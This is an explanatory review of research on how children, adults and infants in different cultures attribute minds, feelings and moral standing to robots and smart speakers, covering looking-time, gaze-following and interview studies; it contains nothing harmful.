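# How age and culture change people's judgments about whether machines have minds

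## What it is to attribute a mind to a machine, and the two accounts compared

Mind attribution means treating or describing something as having mental states such as beliefs, intentions or feelings. People constantly do this with one another, and most sometimes do it with pets, storms, cars that won't start, and machines that move or talk. Young children attribute thoughts and feelings to robots and smart speakers more often than older children and adults do, and how readily people attribute minds to machines also varies between countries. Researchers can study these differences without settling whether a machine has a mind, because they are studying human judgments.

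A preschooler who has just played with a robot dog will probably say that it has some kind of mental life. *Behaving as or behaving as if?* (Severson and Carlson, 2010), a review of children's ideas about robots, describes an experiment in which 66% of preschool children credited such a dog with mental states, social rapport and moral standing, though only 25% thought it was animate. An adult will probably say that a machine has no mental life. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that any AI system could perceive or feel anything at that time. The comparison is rough because the children had an animal-shaped machine in front of them, while the adults were estimating a probability for AI systems in general. Children's readiness to attribute a mind also does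 not steadily decline with age. In another study in the 2010 review, 74% of 7- to 15-year-olds said that a robot dog could have feelings, with no significant difference between the age groups.

### What people say and what they do

These figures record explicit judgments, which are answers to direct questions such as "Can this robot feel sad?" An implicit response is behaviour, such as following a robot's gaze or being polite to a computer, that suggests a person is treating something as an agent, whatever the person would say about it.

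The same person can treat a computer socially and still deny that it has human traits. In experiments that Severson and Carlson summarise, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues found that adults gave a computer tutor kinder feedback when the tutor asked for it than when they filled in a paper form. Adults also responded better to computers that flattered them. Yet when asked, the same adults said that human traits do not belong in a description of a computer. Nass and a co-author, Youngme Moon, thought that people were applying social habits without thinking. The psychologist Herbert Clark thought instead that the adults were knowingly playing along, much as children do in a shared game. If Clark is right, politeness to a computer is poor evidence of any hidden belief about it.

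It is similarly hard to tell whether children mean what they say about machines. Piaget (1929), in *The Child's Conception of the World*, imagined a child who thinks himself alone and says to a road roller, "Have you flattened out all those big stones?" Piaget wrote that nobody can tell from a single remark whether the child is playing or really takes the machine for a person. Severson and Carlson consider, without settling, whether children who attribute feelings to robots are only pretending. They do not dismiss the possibility, because roughly two-thirds of children between 3 and 7 engage in imaginary play. But children make up the characters in ordinary pretend play, whereas a robot's character is built in by its designers, and from about the age of 4 children know that fictional characters are not real.

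Explicit judgments also depend on how much people are asked to concede. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies in which 967 people watched or interacted with the same humanoid robot. Participants rated the robot on twenty capacities, such as moving on its own, feeling happy and telling right from wrong, and then said yes or no to whether it had "a mind". High ratings for emotion were moderately associated with a yes. Ratings of the robot's perception and action were at most weakly associated with the answer, and ratings of its social and moral reasoning did not significantly predict it. An adult may therefore credit a robot with a fair amount of competence and still deny that it has a mind. Koban and Banks raise the possibility that some people said no out of embarrassment, since those who have just socialised with a machine may not want to admit what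 they felt.

### Agency and experience

Much of this research takes its vocabulary from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a one-page paper about a set of online surveys. Respondents compared thirteen characters: seven living humans ranging from a fetus to the respondent, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, and Kismet, an expressive robot head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In each survey, respondents answered one question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 pairs on a five-point scale. Eighteen surveys concerned mental capacities, and six concerned personal judgments, such as which character the respondent would save from destruction. The analysis covered 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

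The team averaged the ratings of each character on each capacity. They then used principal components analysis, which reduces many correlated measures to a few underlying dimensions, to find which capacities rose and fell together from character to character. The analysis produced two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel. Hunger, fear and pain define it most strongly, and it also includes pleasure, rage and joy. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan, remember and control oneself, and self-control, morality and memory define it most strongly. Kismet scored very low on experience and modestly on agency. God also scored low on experience but very high on agency.

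The distinction matters because each dimension is linked to a different moral attitude. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). Their reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). So a child who says that a robot can think and a child who says that it can be sad are making different claims about how people ought to treat it. *Feeling robots and human zombies*, a later paper that uses the same two dimensions, traces people's unease about very human-looking robots to the impression that the robots can feel.

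Still, the two dimensions are less separate than their names suggest. Experience alone accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings and agency for 8%, so respondents were mostly ranking the characters from less mind to more. Consciousness correlated about equally with both dimensions. Respondents judged Kismet from a photograph and a short text, which said that the robot "perceives" social signals and sends back "his own signals". This wording may have encouraged them to attribute more of a mind to it. The sample also leaves out most of the people whose judgments are in question here. According to the supplement to Gray and colleagues' paper, respondents averaged 30 years of age and none was younger than 12. Of the sample, 78% were White, 5% Asian and 70% Christian. The survey could not show whether a five-year-old or a villager in rural Japan sorts minds along the same two dimensions.

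The study found some variation among its respondents, with Republicans seeing less agency in the robot than Democrats did. But this was one of 23 significant differences among 234 comparisons, and about a dozen would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Other researchers have since divided the mind differently. Koban and Banks describe one model, by the psychologist Bertram Malle, that splits agency into a basic part (perceiving, remembering, communicating) and a social and moral part. This division is useful for robots that can find their way around a room but have no sense of right and wrong.

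### Childhood animism, cultural animism and anthropomorphism

The word "animism" has two meanings in this literature. One is childhood animism, young children's tendency to treat some inanimate things as alive or aware. In Piaget's classic description, children at first take anything at all to be conscious, then only things that can move, then only things that move of their own accord, and finally only animals. Airenti (2018) notes in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* that this progression lasts until about age 12.

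Piaget studied these beliefs through what he called the clinical method, an open conversation modelled on a psychiatrist's interview. He distrusted fixed questionnaires because the wording of a question can suggest an answer. "What makes the sun move?" implies that something pushes it, so a child who had always thought the sun was alive might make up something to push it. He therefore based his questions on ones children had asked unprompted, such as that of a boy of six and a half who saw a ball roll towards an adult and asked, "Does it know you're there?" Piaget then varied his wording and offered counter-suggestions to see which answers held up. A six-year-old who said that the sun follows people when they walk would have to work out whom it follows when two people walk in opposite directions. Airenti points out that such questioning made children state as a belief something they had probably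 never thought about.

Piaget's explanation was that young children do not yet separate their own mental life from the world around them. Critics have attacked both the explanation and the evidence. Gelman and colleagues, in *What Preschoolers Know About Animate and Inanimate Objects*, criticized his choice of objects. Small children know little about the sun, the moon and the wind, which all seem to move without an outside cause, so a wrong answer about them may not mean that children think animistically. Even 3-year-olds know a good deal about the difference between animate and inanimate when the things they are asked about are familiar. Severson and Carlson cite work in which 3- and 4-year-olds explained an animal's movement by something inside the animal and an artifact's movement by batteries or electricity.

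The psychologist Susan Carey raised a different objection, that preschoolers have no biological concept of life for the word "alive" to express. Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2016), in *Theories of Development*, report that preschoolers confuse being alive with being active, real, visible or simply existing, and often deny that plants are alive. Carey's daughter, at 3, found it funny that people can see statues even though statues are not alive, because they would never see her dead grandfather again. A child who calls the wind alive may mean only that it is active. In Carey's view, such children lack a theory in which food, air and water keep a body going and death is the failure of that system.

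Researchers disagree about when children acquire that theory. *Young Children's Personifying and Vitalistic Biology* attributes to Carey's 1985 work the claim that children explain biological events in psychological terms until around 10, but cites several studies that found biological knowledge much earlier. By 2016, Carey and colleagues put the average age at 6 or 7, with some children beginning at 4 or 5. They also argue that learning facts is not enough to acquire the theory. Adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs reasoning but leaves language and factual learning largely intact, knew as many facts about animals as typical 12-year-olds, but none had the understanding of life and death that typical 6-year-olds reach.

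Asking people whether a machine is alive is a poor way to test whether they attribute a mind to it. Severson and Carlson report that children as young as 4 rarely call a robot alive, yet say it can think and have emotions.

Cultural animism is a tradition of belief or practice in which objects, places or natural things can have spirit or vitality. Adults hold it and teach it, and it is not a sign of immature reasoning. Piaget linked children's animism to that of adults in societies he regarded as "primitive", but Airenti rejects that link. When writers on robots discuss cultural animism, they most often mention Japan's Shinto tradition. Anthropomorphism, which is ascribing human characteristics to something that is not human, overlaps with cultural animism but is not the same. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, observe that someone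 may regard a river or a mountain as animated or sacred without giving it a human psychology.

Airenti doubts that anthropomorphism is a belief. People curse a door that sticks, then treat it as an ordinary object once it opens. On her account, they do this because their interaction with the door has changed, and this is as true of adults as of children. Researchers also do not know whether anthropomorphism draws on exactly the same process as theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* treats the extent of the overlap as an open question.

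### Why anthropomorphism varies: three factors

*On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives an influential psychological explanation of the variation that combines one cognitive factor with two motives.

The cognitive factor is knowledge about humans that comes readily to mind. Everyone learns early and in great detail what people are like. When people meet an unfamiliar thing that acts, they start from that knowledge, then correct for the differences if they know of any and make the effort. Anything that brings humans to mind makes them rely more on that knowledge. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists a human-like body, a voice, gestures and even apparent membership of one's own group among the robot features that have this effect.

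One motive for attributing a mind to a machine is the wish to predict what it will do. When a machine behaves unpredictably and its next move matters, people can cope with it more easily if they suppose it wants something. The other motive is the wish for company, which leads people with too little human contact to find company elsewhere.

Age is relevant to each factor. Young children know a lot about people but have few other ideas about how a machine works, so they have little knowledge with which to correct a first impression that it is like a person. As they become more competent, they should have less need to treat things as persons in order to make sense of them. Their early attachments should also affect how much they look to objects for company. Culture affects people's experience of non-human things and what they hear others say about them. It may also affect the motives, since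 societies differ in how uncomfortable they find uncertainty and how closely they bind individuals to a group. Epley and colleagues offer these as predictions for others to test.

On this account, children's anthropomorphism is more than confusion. Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review centred on children and voice assistants, stress that young children who treat a toy as a person usually know that it isn't one. They add that children who grow up hearing adults talk to a device, and hearing it answer, may form a different idea of what is distinctively human, which complicates any theory that starts from knowledge of humans.

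### A fixed tracker or a learned capacity

Two accounts of mind attribution differ on how deeply age and culture influence it. On the fixed-tracker account, people have an evolved detector, and experience does not change how it responds to given cues. These are agency cues, perceptible features that prompt people to treat something as an agent. They include a face, speech, self-started movement, and contingency, which means responding in step with what another party does, as in turn-taking.

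The evolutionary argument comes largely from the study of religion. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie describes a jogger in bear country who mistakes a boulder for a bear. Running from a boulder wastes a little effort, while ignoring a bear can be fatal. Suppose the shape is a bear with probability *p*, a false alarm does harm *c*, and a miss does harm *C*. Running is better when *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when *p* exceeds *c*/(*c* + *C*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the jogger should run from anything with more than a 1% chance of being a bear, and will be wrong most of the time. Justin Barrett, a psychologist of religion, drew on Guthrie's reasoning to propose a Hyperactive Agency Detection Device, an inherited readiness to find agents where there are none.

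This reasoning explains why a detector might be over-sensitive, but it does not show that the detector is fixed. Freire and colleagues, who set out Barrett's proposal, also describe culture as filtering and amplifying such dispositions. The argument that the detector is fixed rests more on impressions that persist in people who know better. Freire and colleagues cite Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's animation of moving geometric shapes. Viewers describe pursuit, conflict, fear and escape, though none of them believes that a triangle can be afraid. A defender of the fixed detector can argue that robots likewise give adults and children the same impression, and that adults have learned to overrule it, or at least to keep it out of their answers. Airenti is not persuaded that the jogger's mistake is the right model, because a second look at the boulder ends the illusion, whereas people keep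 scolding cars they have owned for years.

On the learned-capacity account, experience changes the attribution itself as well as what people are willing to say about it. This lasting change in attribution, called recalibration, affects which things people credit with minds or how much weight they give each cue. The account does not require infants to start from nothing. Many developmental psychologists think children's understanding of minds resembles a theory, which children revise as evidence comes in. Carey's work on biology offers a precedent for a deeper change, in which children acquire concepts they did not have before. But Carey and colleagues hold that some basic theories appear in infancy and in every culture, while others are cultural achievements that each child has to rebuild. How children come to understand "alive" cannot settle which of these groups judgments about robot minds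 belong to.

A study that Severson and Carlson cite suggests what recalibration might look like. Children with more experience of robots were less likely to call a robot alive and more likely to call it intelligent, in a way that differs from human or animal intelligence. Experience was associated with a change in which attributes children gave robots, rather than a general decline in them. However, the study compared different children, and those who seek out robots may have had different ideas about them from the start.

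In their pure forms, the two accounts lead to different predictions, but several theories fall between them, for example by combining an inherited starting point with later learning.

| | If the tracker is fixed | If the capacity is learned |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | Infants respond to agency cues early, with little relevant experience, and in much the same way everywhere. | Infants may respond early to some cues, but what they have seen particular things do soon affects the response. |
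| Change with age | Explicit judgments may change as children pick up facts and manners. Implicit responses to the same cue stay level. | Explicit judgments and implicit responses both change, and experience with machines predicts the change better than age alone. |
| Differences between cultures | People differ in what they say about machines and in which machines they meet. The same cues still draw the same implicit responses. | Differences extend to implicit responses and to the weight of each cue, and they follow local experience and teaching. |
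| Training | Explanation can alter an answer, but the first impression survives and returns when people have no time to reflect. | Suitable experience alters the first impression too. The change lasts and carries over to machines that people have not met before. |

Explicit answers alone will seldom decide between these columns, because both allow for adults talking differently from children. The row on age is also hard to test because a study that compares 5-year-olds with 40-year-olds in the same year also compares two generations, the younger of which may have lived with talking speakers since birth. Severson and Carlson therefore recommended following several age groups over time, so that researchers could separate the effects of growing older from those of growing up with more sophisticated machines.

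## Infants and the cues that make an object look like an agent

Infants have had almost no chance to form opinions about machines. Hiraki (2006), in *赤ちゃん学とロボット学* ("Infant science and robotics"), gives this as the reason for showing robots to babies. Adults' background knowledge and fixed ideas can hide how people come to distinguish humans from machines. A 10-month-old can't say whether a robot thinks, so researchers rely on implicit responses, mainly where infants look and for how long.

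### Looking times and gaze following

Infants tend to look longer at events that go against what they expect. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe the violation-of-expectation method, which relies on this tendency. An experimenter shows an infant one kind of event, often several times, and then two new events that differ in some important respect. If infants look longer at one of the new events, researchers infer that they expected the other.

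Much of the later work follows an experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998, which *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes. Infants of 6 and 9 months watched a person reach for one of two objects, such as a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right. The objects then swapped places. In one test, the person reached to the same place as before, which now held the other object. In the other test, she reached to the new place for the original object. Infants looked longer when she reached for the other object. If they had remembered only where her arm went, the reach to the new place should have surprised them more.

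A less generous explanation is that novelty alone may have held the infants' attention. In an experiment of the same type, reported in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, 9-month-olds spent more of the first phase looking at the object the agent went to than at the other one, so the other object was still fairly new to them when the agent later approached it. According to the same paper, simple visual factors easily bias looking times.

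In a gaze-following experiment, a person or object faces the infant and then turns to one side. A coder who does not know which way it turned records where the infant looks. Adults look where another person is looking but not where a swivel chair points, so following is a plausible sign that the infant thinks the person or object can see. Brooks and Meltzoff (2005), in *The development of gaze following and its relation to language*, tested 96 infants with an adult who turned her head, eyes open or closed. At 10 and 11 months, infants followed more often when her eyes were open. At 9 months, whether her eyes were open made no difference.

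### Faces and contingency

Infants can follow the gaze of something other than a person. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, seated 12-month-olds opposite a brown, furry object about the size of a dog, with a bulge at one end. The bulge had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants and no facial features for others. For some infants, the object also responded contingently, beeping when they made a sound and flashing a light when they moved. For the rest, it beeped and flashed just as often, but in time with another infant's session. Another group faced an adult stranger, who responded to them with murmurs and winks.

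After a minute of this, the object or person turned 45 degrees to the left or right. Each infant saw four turns. The score was the number of looks in the direction of the turn minus the number in the opposite direction, so an infant who looked around at random would score about zero. The analysis included 80 of the 83 infants tested.

| What the infant faced | Average score |
|---|---|
| Responsive adult | 1.62 |
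| Object with a face, contingent | 1.54 |
| Object without a face, contingent | 1.35 |
| Object with a face, not contingent | 1.18 |
| Object without a face, not contingent | −0.46 |

Infants followed reliably in every condition except the last. Either cue was enough. Infants followed no more reliably when the furry object had both cues than when it had one, and no more reliably for a real person than for the object with both.

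This pattern fits poorly with two accounts of gaze following that don't assume infants attribute minds. The first holds that a turning head is a built-in signal to look the same way, but the object that infants ignored had the same general shape, fur and turning movement as the ones they followed. The second holds that infants learn from their carers that interesting things tend to lie where heads turn. That explains why they follow people, but it needs an extra assumption to explain why they also follow a faceless object that beeps at the right moments. Johnson and colleagues grant that infants might just have a category of "contingent" things. They prefer the explanation that infants attribute intentions because it gives a reason for contingency to matter, though they say their results do not settle the debate.

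In an earlier experiment they cite, adults watched the same object and explained why it had turned. In the three object conditions where infants had followed its turn, adults gave explanations such as "it was looking around the room." When the object had neither cue, most adults described it as a brown thing that made noise and turned. So adults and infants responded to the same cues, although infants may not have interpreted them as adults did.

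Infants younger than a year also respond to robot faces. PsyPost's *Robots eye contact elicits human-like responses in infants* describes a study in which 114 infants aged 6 to 8 months faced a person, a small humanoid robot called Nao or a vase. The person and the robot looked either straight at the infant or away.

### Self-started movement

If infants learn about goals by watching people, they should attribute goals to people before they attribute them to other things. If they instead have a specialised system that responds to features such as self-started movement, they should show no such delay. Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, tested this with 5-month-olds, at that time the youngest infants known to attribute goals to people. In two experiments, the infants treated the actions of a self-moving box as goal-directed. This is evidence against a long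 delay, but the infants could still have learned about goals from people, since they had already watched people for five months and may generalise quickly.

Infants of this age also have different expectations about things that move themselves. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* describes another experiment with 5-month-olds and a box. Infants who had seen only a hand push the box were surprised when it reversed direction, stayed still when something hit it or hung in the air when a hand let go, but infants who had seen it move by itself were not.

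Expecting a box to move in unusual ways is different from thinking that it is trying to get somewhere. The same paper cites a series of findings, many from little-noticed control conditions, in which simple self-started motion was neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to attribute goals. For example, the furry object appeared to turn by itself in every condition, including the one in which infants ignored where it pointed.

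### Watching a robot with other people

The furry object responded to the infants, but Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010), in *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants*, tested whether watching a machine respond to someone else is enough for infants to treat it as an agent. They seated 64 infants aged 18 months opposite a metallic humanoid robot, 50 cm tall, with two black camera rims where eyes would be.

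One group of infants saw an experimenter and the robot go through ten short exchanges. She asked, "Where is your tummy?" and the robot touched its torso. She raised an arm and the robot did the same, and later she copied the robot. An operator in the next room controlled the robot. A second group saw the robot make the same movements while the experimenter sat still. A third group saw both of them move, but the experimenter performed her part in reverse order, so their actions did not match. The last group saw her perform her part while the robot stayed still. Infants watched for a little under two minutes on average. The experimenter then left, and the robot turned its head towards one of two toys on each of four trials.

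Of the 16 infants who had seen the robot interact, 13 followed its head turn to the correct toy at least once. Seven of 16 did so when the adult had sat still, 9 of 16 when the movements had not matched, and 3 of 16 when the robot had done nothing. The robot looked the same throughout, so its human shape alone cannot explain the differences.

The effect was modest, however. Infants gained a point when their first look on a trial went to the correct toy and lost one when it went to the wrong toy. Those who had seen the interaction averaged only 0.56 out of 4, though this was the only group average reliably above zero. The gap between 13 and 9 infants could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The biggest gap, between 13 and 3, may also have another cause. Before some trials, the robot raised its arms to attract attention in every group except the one for which it had stayed still.

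Meltzoff and colleagues suggest that infants start with some estimate of whether a thing can see, then revise it as they watch. In the form of Bayes' rule, with *A* for "this thing is an agent that can see" and *e* for what the infant observes:

odds of *A* after *e* = odds of *A* before *e* × P(*e* if *A*) / P(*e* if not *A*)

Suppose an infant begins with odds of 1 to 4 that the robot can see. If touching its torso on request is eight times as probable for a thing that can perceive as for one that can't, the odds rise to 2 to 1. If the robot does nothing when someone speaks to it, the odds fall, because a thing that can perceive is less likely to do nothing than one that can't. That would fit the low score of the infants who saw a motionless robot. Meltzoff and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis for later experiments and did not fit such a model to their data.

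All of this is compatible with a fixed tracker. On that view, infants learn whether a particular robot is an agent, but the weight they give each cue (the fraction in the formula) stays as evolution set it. Recalibration would change those weights, or infants' initial odds that the next robot is an agent, but an experiment with one robot and one short session could not detect either change.

Infants also seem to form expectations about how people should treat a robot. Hiraki describes an experiment he and his colleagues ran (Arita et al., 2005) with 10-month-olds and Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. For about a minute, some infants watched film of the robot interacting with a person, while others watched a robot that did not interact. All then saw films of a person talking to the robot and of a person talking to another person.

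Infants who had seen the robot interact with a person looked equally long at both scenes. Those who had seen it fail to interact looked longer when someone talked to the robot, as though they found this odd. Hiraki concludes that infants judge a possible conversation partner by whether it responds to people, not by its appearance alone. But the first group had just watched a person and the robot together, so seeing someone talk to it may simply have been more familiar to them.

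### Preschoolers and the gaze of a robot

Infants can follow a robot's gaze without learning from it. *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* (Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which a robot's gaze had little influence on infants. In one, infants followed a humanoid robot's gaze to an object but did not learn the word for it. In the other, 12-month-olds came to prefer objects that a person had looked at, but the gaze of the robot Robovie did not change their preferences.

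Manzi and colleagues then tested 58 Italian children aged 3 to 5. The children watched videos in which a person and Robovie each looked at one of two objects. They said which object the person or robot preferred and which one they liked themselves. They consistently thought that the person preferred the object she had looked at, but they did not draw this conclusion about the robot. Neither the person's gaze nor the robot's affected which object the children liked.

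The researchers also asked the children what mental states each agent had. Children who attributed more mental states to the person were better at working out the person's preference, but there was no such link for the robot. The children's answers about mental states did not depend on how well they did on a false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue.

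These findings conflict less with the infant results than they first appear to. The robot in the videos, Robovie, gave few cues beyond turning its head, because its eyes always point where its head does, and the children did not interact with it. Infants in Meltzoff's experiment rarely followed the gaze of a robot that had shown no sign of responding to anyone. Manzi and colleagues cite a study in which preschoolers used a robot's gaze and posture to learn words during an interactive lesson. The children in the video study also faced a harder question, because saying which object a robot likes requires crediting it with a preference, while a child can look where it looks without forming any opinion about it.

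The Italian result is evidence against a simple detector that makes people see a preference whenever a pair of eyes is turned towards an object. It is weaker evidence against more careful versions of the fixed tracker, because the children gave explicit judgments. Some may have had the impression that the robot liked something but discounted it when they answered.

Adults did better at the same kind of task. In *Theory of Mind Abilities*, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues found that adults could infer a preference from the robot's gaze as well as from the person's, which runs against the usual age difference. There is a similar reversal with Heider and Simmel's moving geometric shapes. Severson and Woodard (2018) report in *Imagining Others' Minds* that 5-year-olds and adults were more likely than 3- and 4-year-olds to see inner states in the shapes.

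People could well become better at interpreting a cue and more sceptical about machines as they get older. *The minds of machines* (Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir, 2023) summarises earlier work as showing that children of all ages and adults respond to the same outward cues, but that older children are less willing to attribute mental capacities to nonhuman things. Adults may also have understood the question differently, since someone who doubts that a robot prefers anything can still work out which object the experimenter has in mind.

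### What infants may have learned already

The infants in these experiments treated an object that beeped in reply as something that might also be looking at things, though nobody had taught them to. This shows that people can be sensitive to agency cues without instruction and before they can talk about them. That sensitivity may still depend on experience, because by 12 months an infant has spent thousands of waking hours among people with faces who respond when the infant moves or makes a noise.

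Newborns have had much less time to learn. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review, reports that babies look preferentially at faces, at eyes and, within a couple of days of birth, at shapes that start moving by themselves. The review links these preferences to a rudimentary system below the brain's cortex that develops further over the next few years. This is good evidence that some cues attract attention almost from the start, but a newborn who watches a moving shape may not think it is trying to do anything.

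Gaze following appears to depend more on learning. In the eye-tracking experiment reported in *Infants learn to follow gaze in stages*, 6-month-olds did not follow gaze, and infants of 12 and 18 months followed it from side to side but not up and down. A robot model that learned to follow gaze had predicted this limitation. If infants followed gaze because they understood that people see things, we would expect them to follow it up and down too. However, Manzi and colleagues cite evidence of gaze following by 6 months. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) found that training infants in the laboratory can also change how they respond to gaze.

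Comparing societies is another way to look for the effects of upbringing. *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005) compared German adults and children with Shuar adults from Amazonian Ecuador. People in both societies could judge intentions from movement, without faces or voices to help them. Barrett and colleagues regard the ability to infer intentions as one of the most fundamental human cognitive adaptations.

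An inherited ability would produce this agreement, but so would learning, if the relevant experience is much the same everywhere. Chases probably look alike in Germany and Ecuador, and the Shuar participants were adults who had watched people and animals all their lives. The task also had correct answers, whereas there is no agreed answer against which to check people's judgments about whether a robot has a mind.

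Such comparisons are scarce. Pica, Jackson and colleagues, who worked with the Mundurucu of Amazonia, noted in *Comparing Biological Motion Perception in Two Distinct Human Societies* (2011) how little field research had examined how people perceive the movement of living things. The infant experiments do not provide such a comparison either. Meltzoff's infants were 81% White and mostly from middle- and upper-middle-class families near one American university. In both Meltzoff's and Hiraki's research, infants responded differently to a robot after seeing it interact, but the two experiments used different robots, ages and measures.

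### Goals without minds

Even if some of this sensitivity is inborn, it could be a sensitivity only to goals. An infant can expect an object to take the shortest open route to a target without supposing that the object wants the target or believes anything about the route.

*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) gives this reply some support. In one experiment, twenty-four 12-month-old infants saw one character clear an obstacle from another's path. The second character then either went straight to an object or took a needless detour. Infants looked longer at the detour, so they seemed to understand where the character was going and to expect it to go there efficiently. The Bayes factor was 324, meaning the data were 324 times as probable if infants had this expectation as if they did not.

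A related experiment tested whether infants of the same age have the richer idea that a helper acts to make the other character better off, and found no evidence that they do. This one result does not prove that 12-month-olds lack the idea, since they may have it but not show it with these particular events. But it does show that infants can pass a test of understanding goals without passing a test of understanding what one agent means to do for another.

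Baillargeon and colleagues argue that infants who evaluate how unfamiliar characters treat one another must first identify them as agents, work out their goals and keep track of what information each one has. Gaze following seems to support this view, because it suggests that infants understand that agents see things, which is different from understanding that they have goals. But an infant might also turn to the side simply because interesting things have tended to appear where responsive things point. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where the explanations predict different behaviour, such as when an adult turns with her eyes closed. The experiments with the furry object and the robots had no equivalent of closed eyes.

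Both interpretations concern goals, perception and knowledge, which are closer to agency than to experience. None of these experiments tested whether infants think a box or a robot can feel pain, fear or happiness.

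## Interviews with children about robots and smart speakers

Once children can talk, researchers can ask them whether machines feel pain, fear or happiness, which the infant experiments left out. The children's answers are explicit judgments, so they may not match how the same children would behave with a machine in front of them.

Most interviewers show a child a picture or short video of a machine and ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether it can feel happy. If the child says yes, they ask how much. They score "no" as 0 and the three grades of "yes" as 1, 2 and 3.

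### A boy, a robot and a toy bear

In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) ran four experiments on whether children think a robot can be wronged, and how this relates to the mind they attribute to it. In the first, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard two illustrated stories about a character named Drew. Drew was a human boy for some children, a humanoid robot for others and a toy bear for the rest. In one story a boy pushed Drew to the ground, and in the other a boy called Drew a mean name. The children said whether this had hurt Drew, whether the boy had meant to do it and whether he should get in trouble.

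The researchers also asked about eight mental capacities from Gray and colleagues' surveys. Four concerned agency (self-control, memory, communication and planning) and four concerned experience (anger, fear, hunger and happiness). A child who said that Drew could feel angry chose between "a teeny bit", "a little bit" and "a lot". In the second experiment, 156 US adults with an average age of 34 answered the same questions online. These were the average ratings, from 0 to 3:

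| | Agency, children | Agency, adults | Experience, children | Experience, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human boy | 2.26 | 2.49 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Robot | 2.19 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| Toy bear | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

Children rated the robot about as high as the boy on agency, but lower on experience. Adults also rated the robot fairly high on agency, but hardly higher than the bear on experience. Adults' ratings of the robot were 0.40 points lower than children's for agency and 1.41 points lower for experience.

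Much of this difference isn't specific to machines, since adults also rated the bear's experience 0.96 points lower than children did. Growing up seems to make people less willing to attribute feelings to anything that isn't alive, or perhaps less willing to go along with a story in which a toy has a name. Adults' judgments about agency were more specific to the robot, whose agency they rated far above the bear's.

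Adults thought the boy suffered much more (2.27) than the robot (0.76) or the bear (0.86). Children's average ratings were 2.78 for the boy, 2.40 for the robot and 2.04 for the bear, and only the bear's was reliably lower than the boy's. The children also thought someone who mistreated the robot deserved about as much punishment as someone who mistreated the boy. But when Reinecke and colleagues counted only whether children said yes or no, answers about harm and punishment did not reliably differ even between the bear and the boy. The differences came from the follow-up question about how much. "Hurt" is also a loose word, and a child might say a push hurt a robot because the push could have dented it.

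The ages in the first experiment were spread too unevenly to show when the change happens. In the third, 148 children aged 5 to 10 each judged the boy, the robot and the bear. They answered two questions about agency (telling right from wrong and self-control) and two about experience (hunger and fear), and said whether it was okay to push Drew or call him names. Older children rated the robot further below the boy. This gap widened faster with age for experience than for agency (age coefficients of −0.34 and −0.22). For the bear's agency the coefficient was −0.35, so children's belief in the robot's agency weakened less with age than their belief in the bear's.

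Older children were also more likely to think it was acceptable to mistreat the robot. Children's ratings of the robot's capacity for experience predicted this judgment better than their ratings of its agency, which fits the link Gray and colleagues found between experience and reluctance to harm.

### Sharing tokens with a robot and a rock

Children can say that it is wrong to push a robot without giving anything up, so Reinecke and colleagues used tokens in their fourth experiment, with 151 children aged 5 to 10. Each child received four tokens and could keep them to help pick out a prize or give some away. The children made this choice for a human, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. The researchers predicted that children would give most to the human, less to the robot and least to the bear and the rock.

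In the game, children gave significantly less to the rock than to the human or the robot, but no other difference between recipients was statistically significant. Compared with gifts to the human, gifts to the robot fell with age, though this decline was barely significant. Gifts to the bear fell at about the same rate and gifts to the rock fell faster, so the decline for the robot is poor evidence of a change in how children think about robots.

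Reinecke and colleagues included the token game partly because they worried that younger children were only playing along with the stories. A child who is only pretending that a rock matters has no reason to give up tokens for it, yet some children gave tokens to the rock. The researchers note that the children made every gift in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous. They remain open to the possibility that young children really do think robots have minds and moral standing, but the game did not show whether they do.

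Children who attributed more mental life to a recipient tended to give it more tokens, even after the researchers controlled for which recipient it was. This suggests the game measured some real concern. But a child eager to please an adult might both say yes more often and give more tokens, which would produce the same link.

### Alexa, Roomba and Nao

The robot in those stories was drawn as a human-shaped machine, which few children have at home. In interviews published in 2023, Flanagan and colleagues asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about two household devices, Amazon's Alexa voice assistant and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, and about Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall. They interviewed most of the children in a museum or laboratory in a small city in the northeastern United States. About 82% of the children already knew of Alexa and 69% knew of Roomba, but only 11% knew of Nao.

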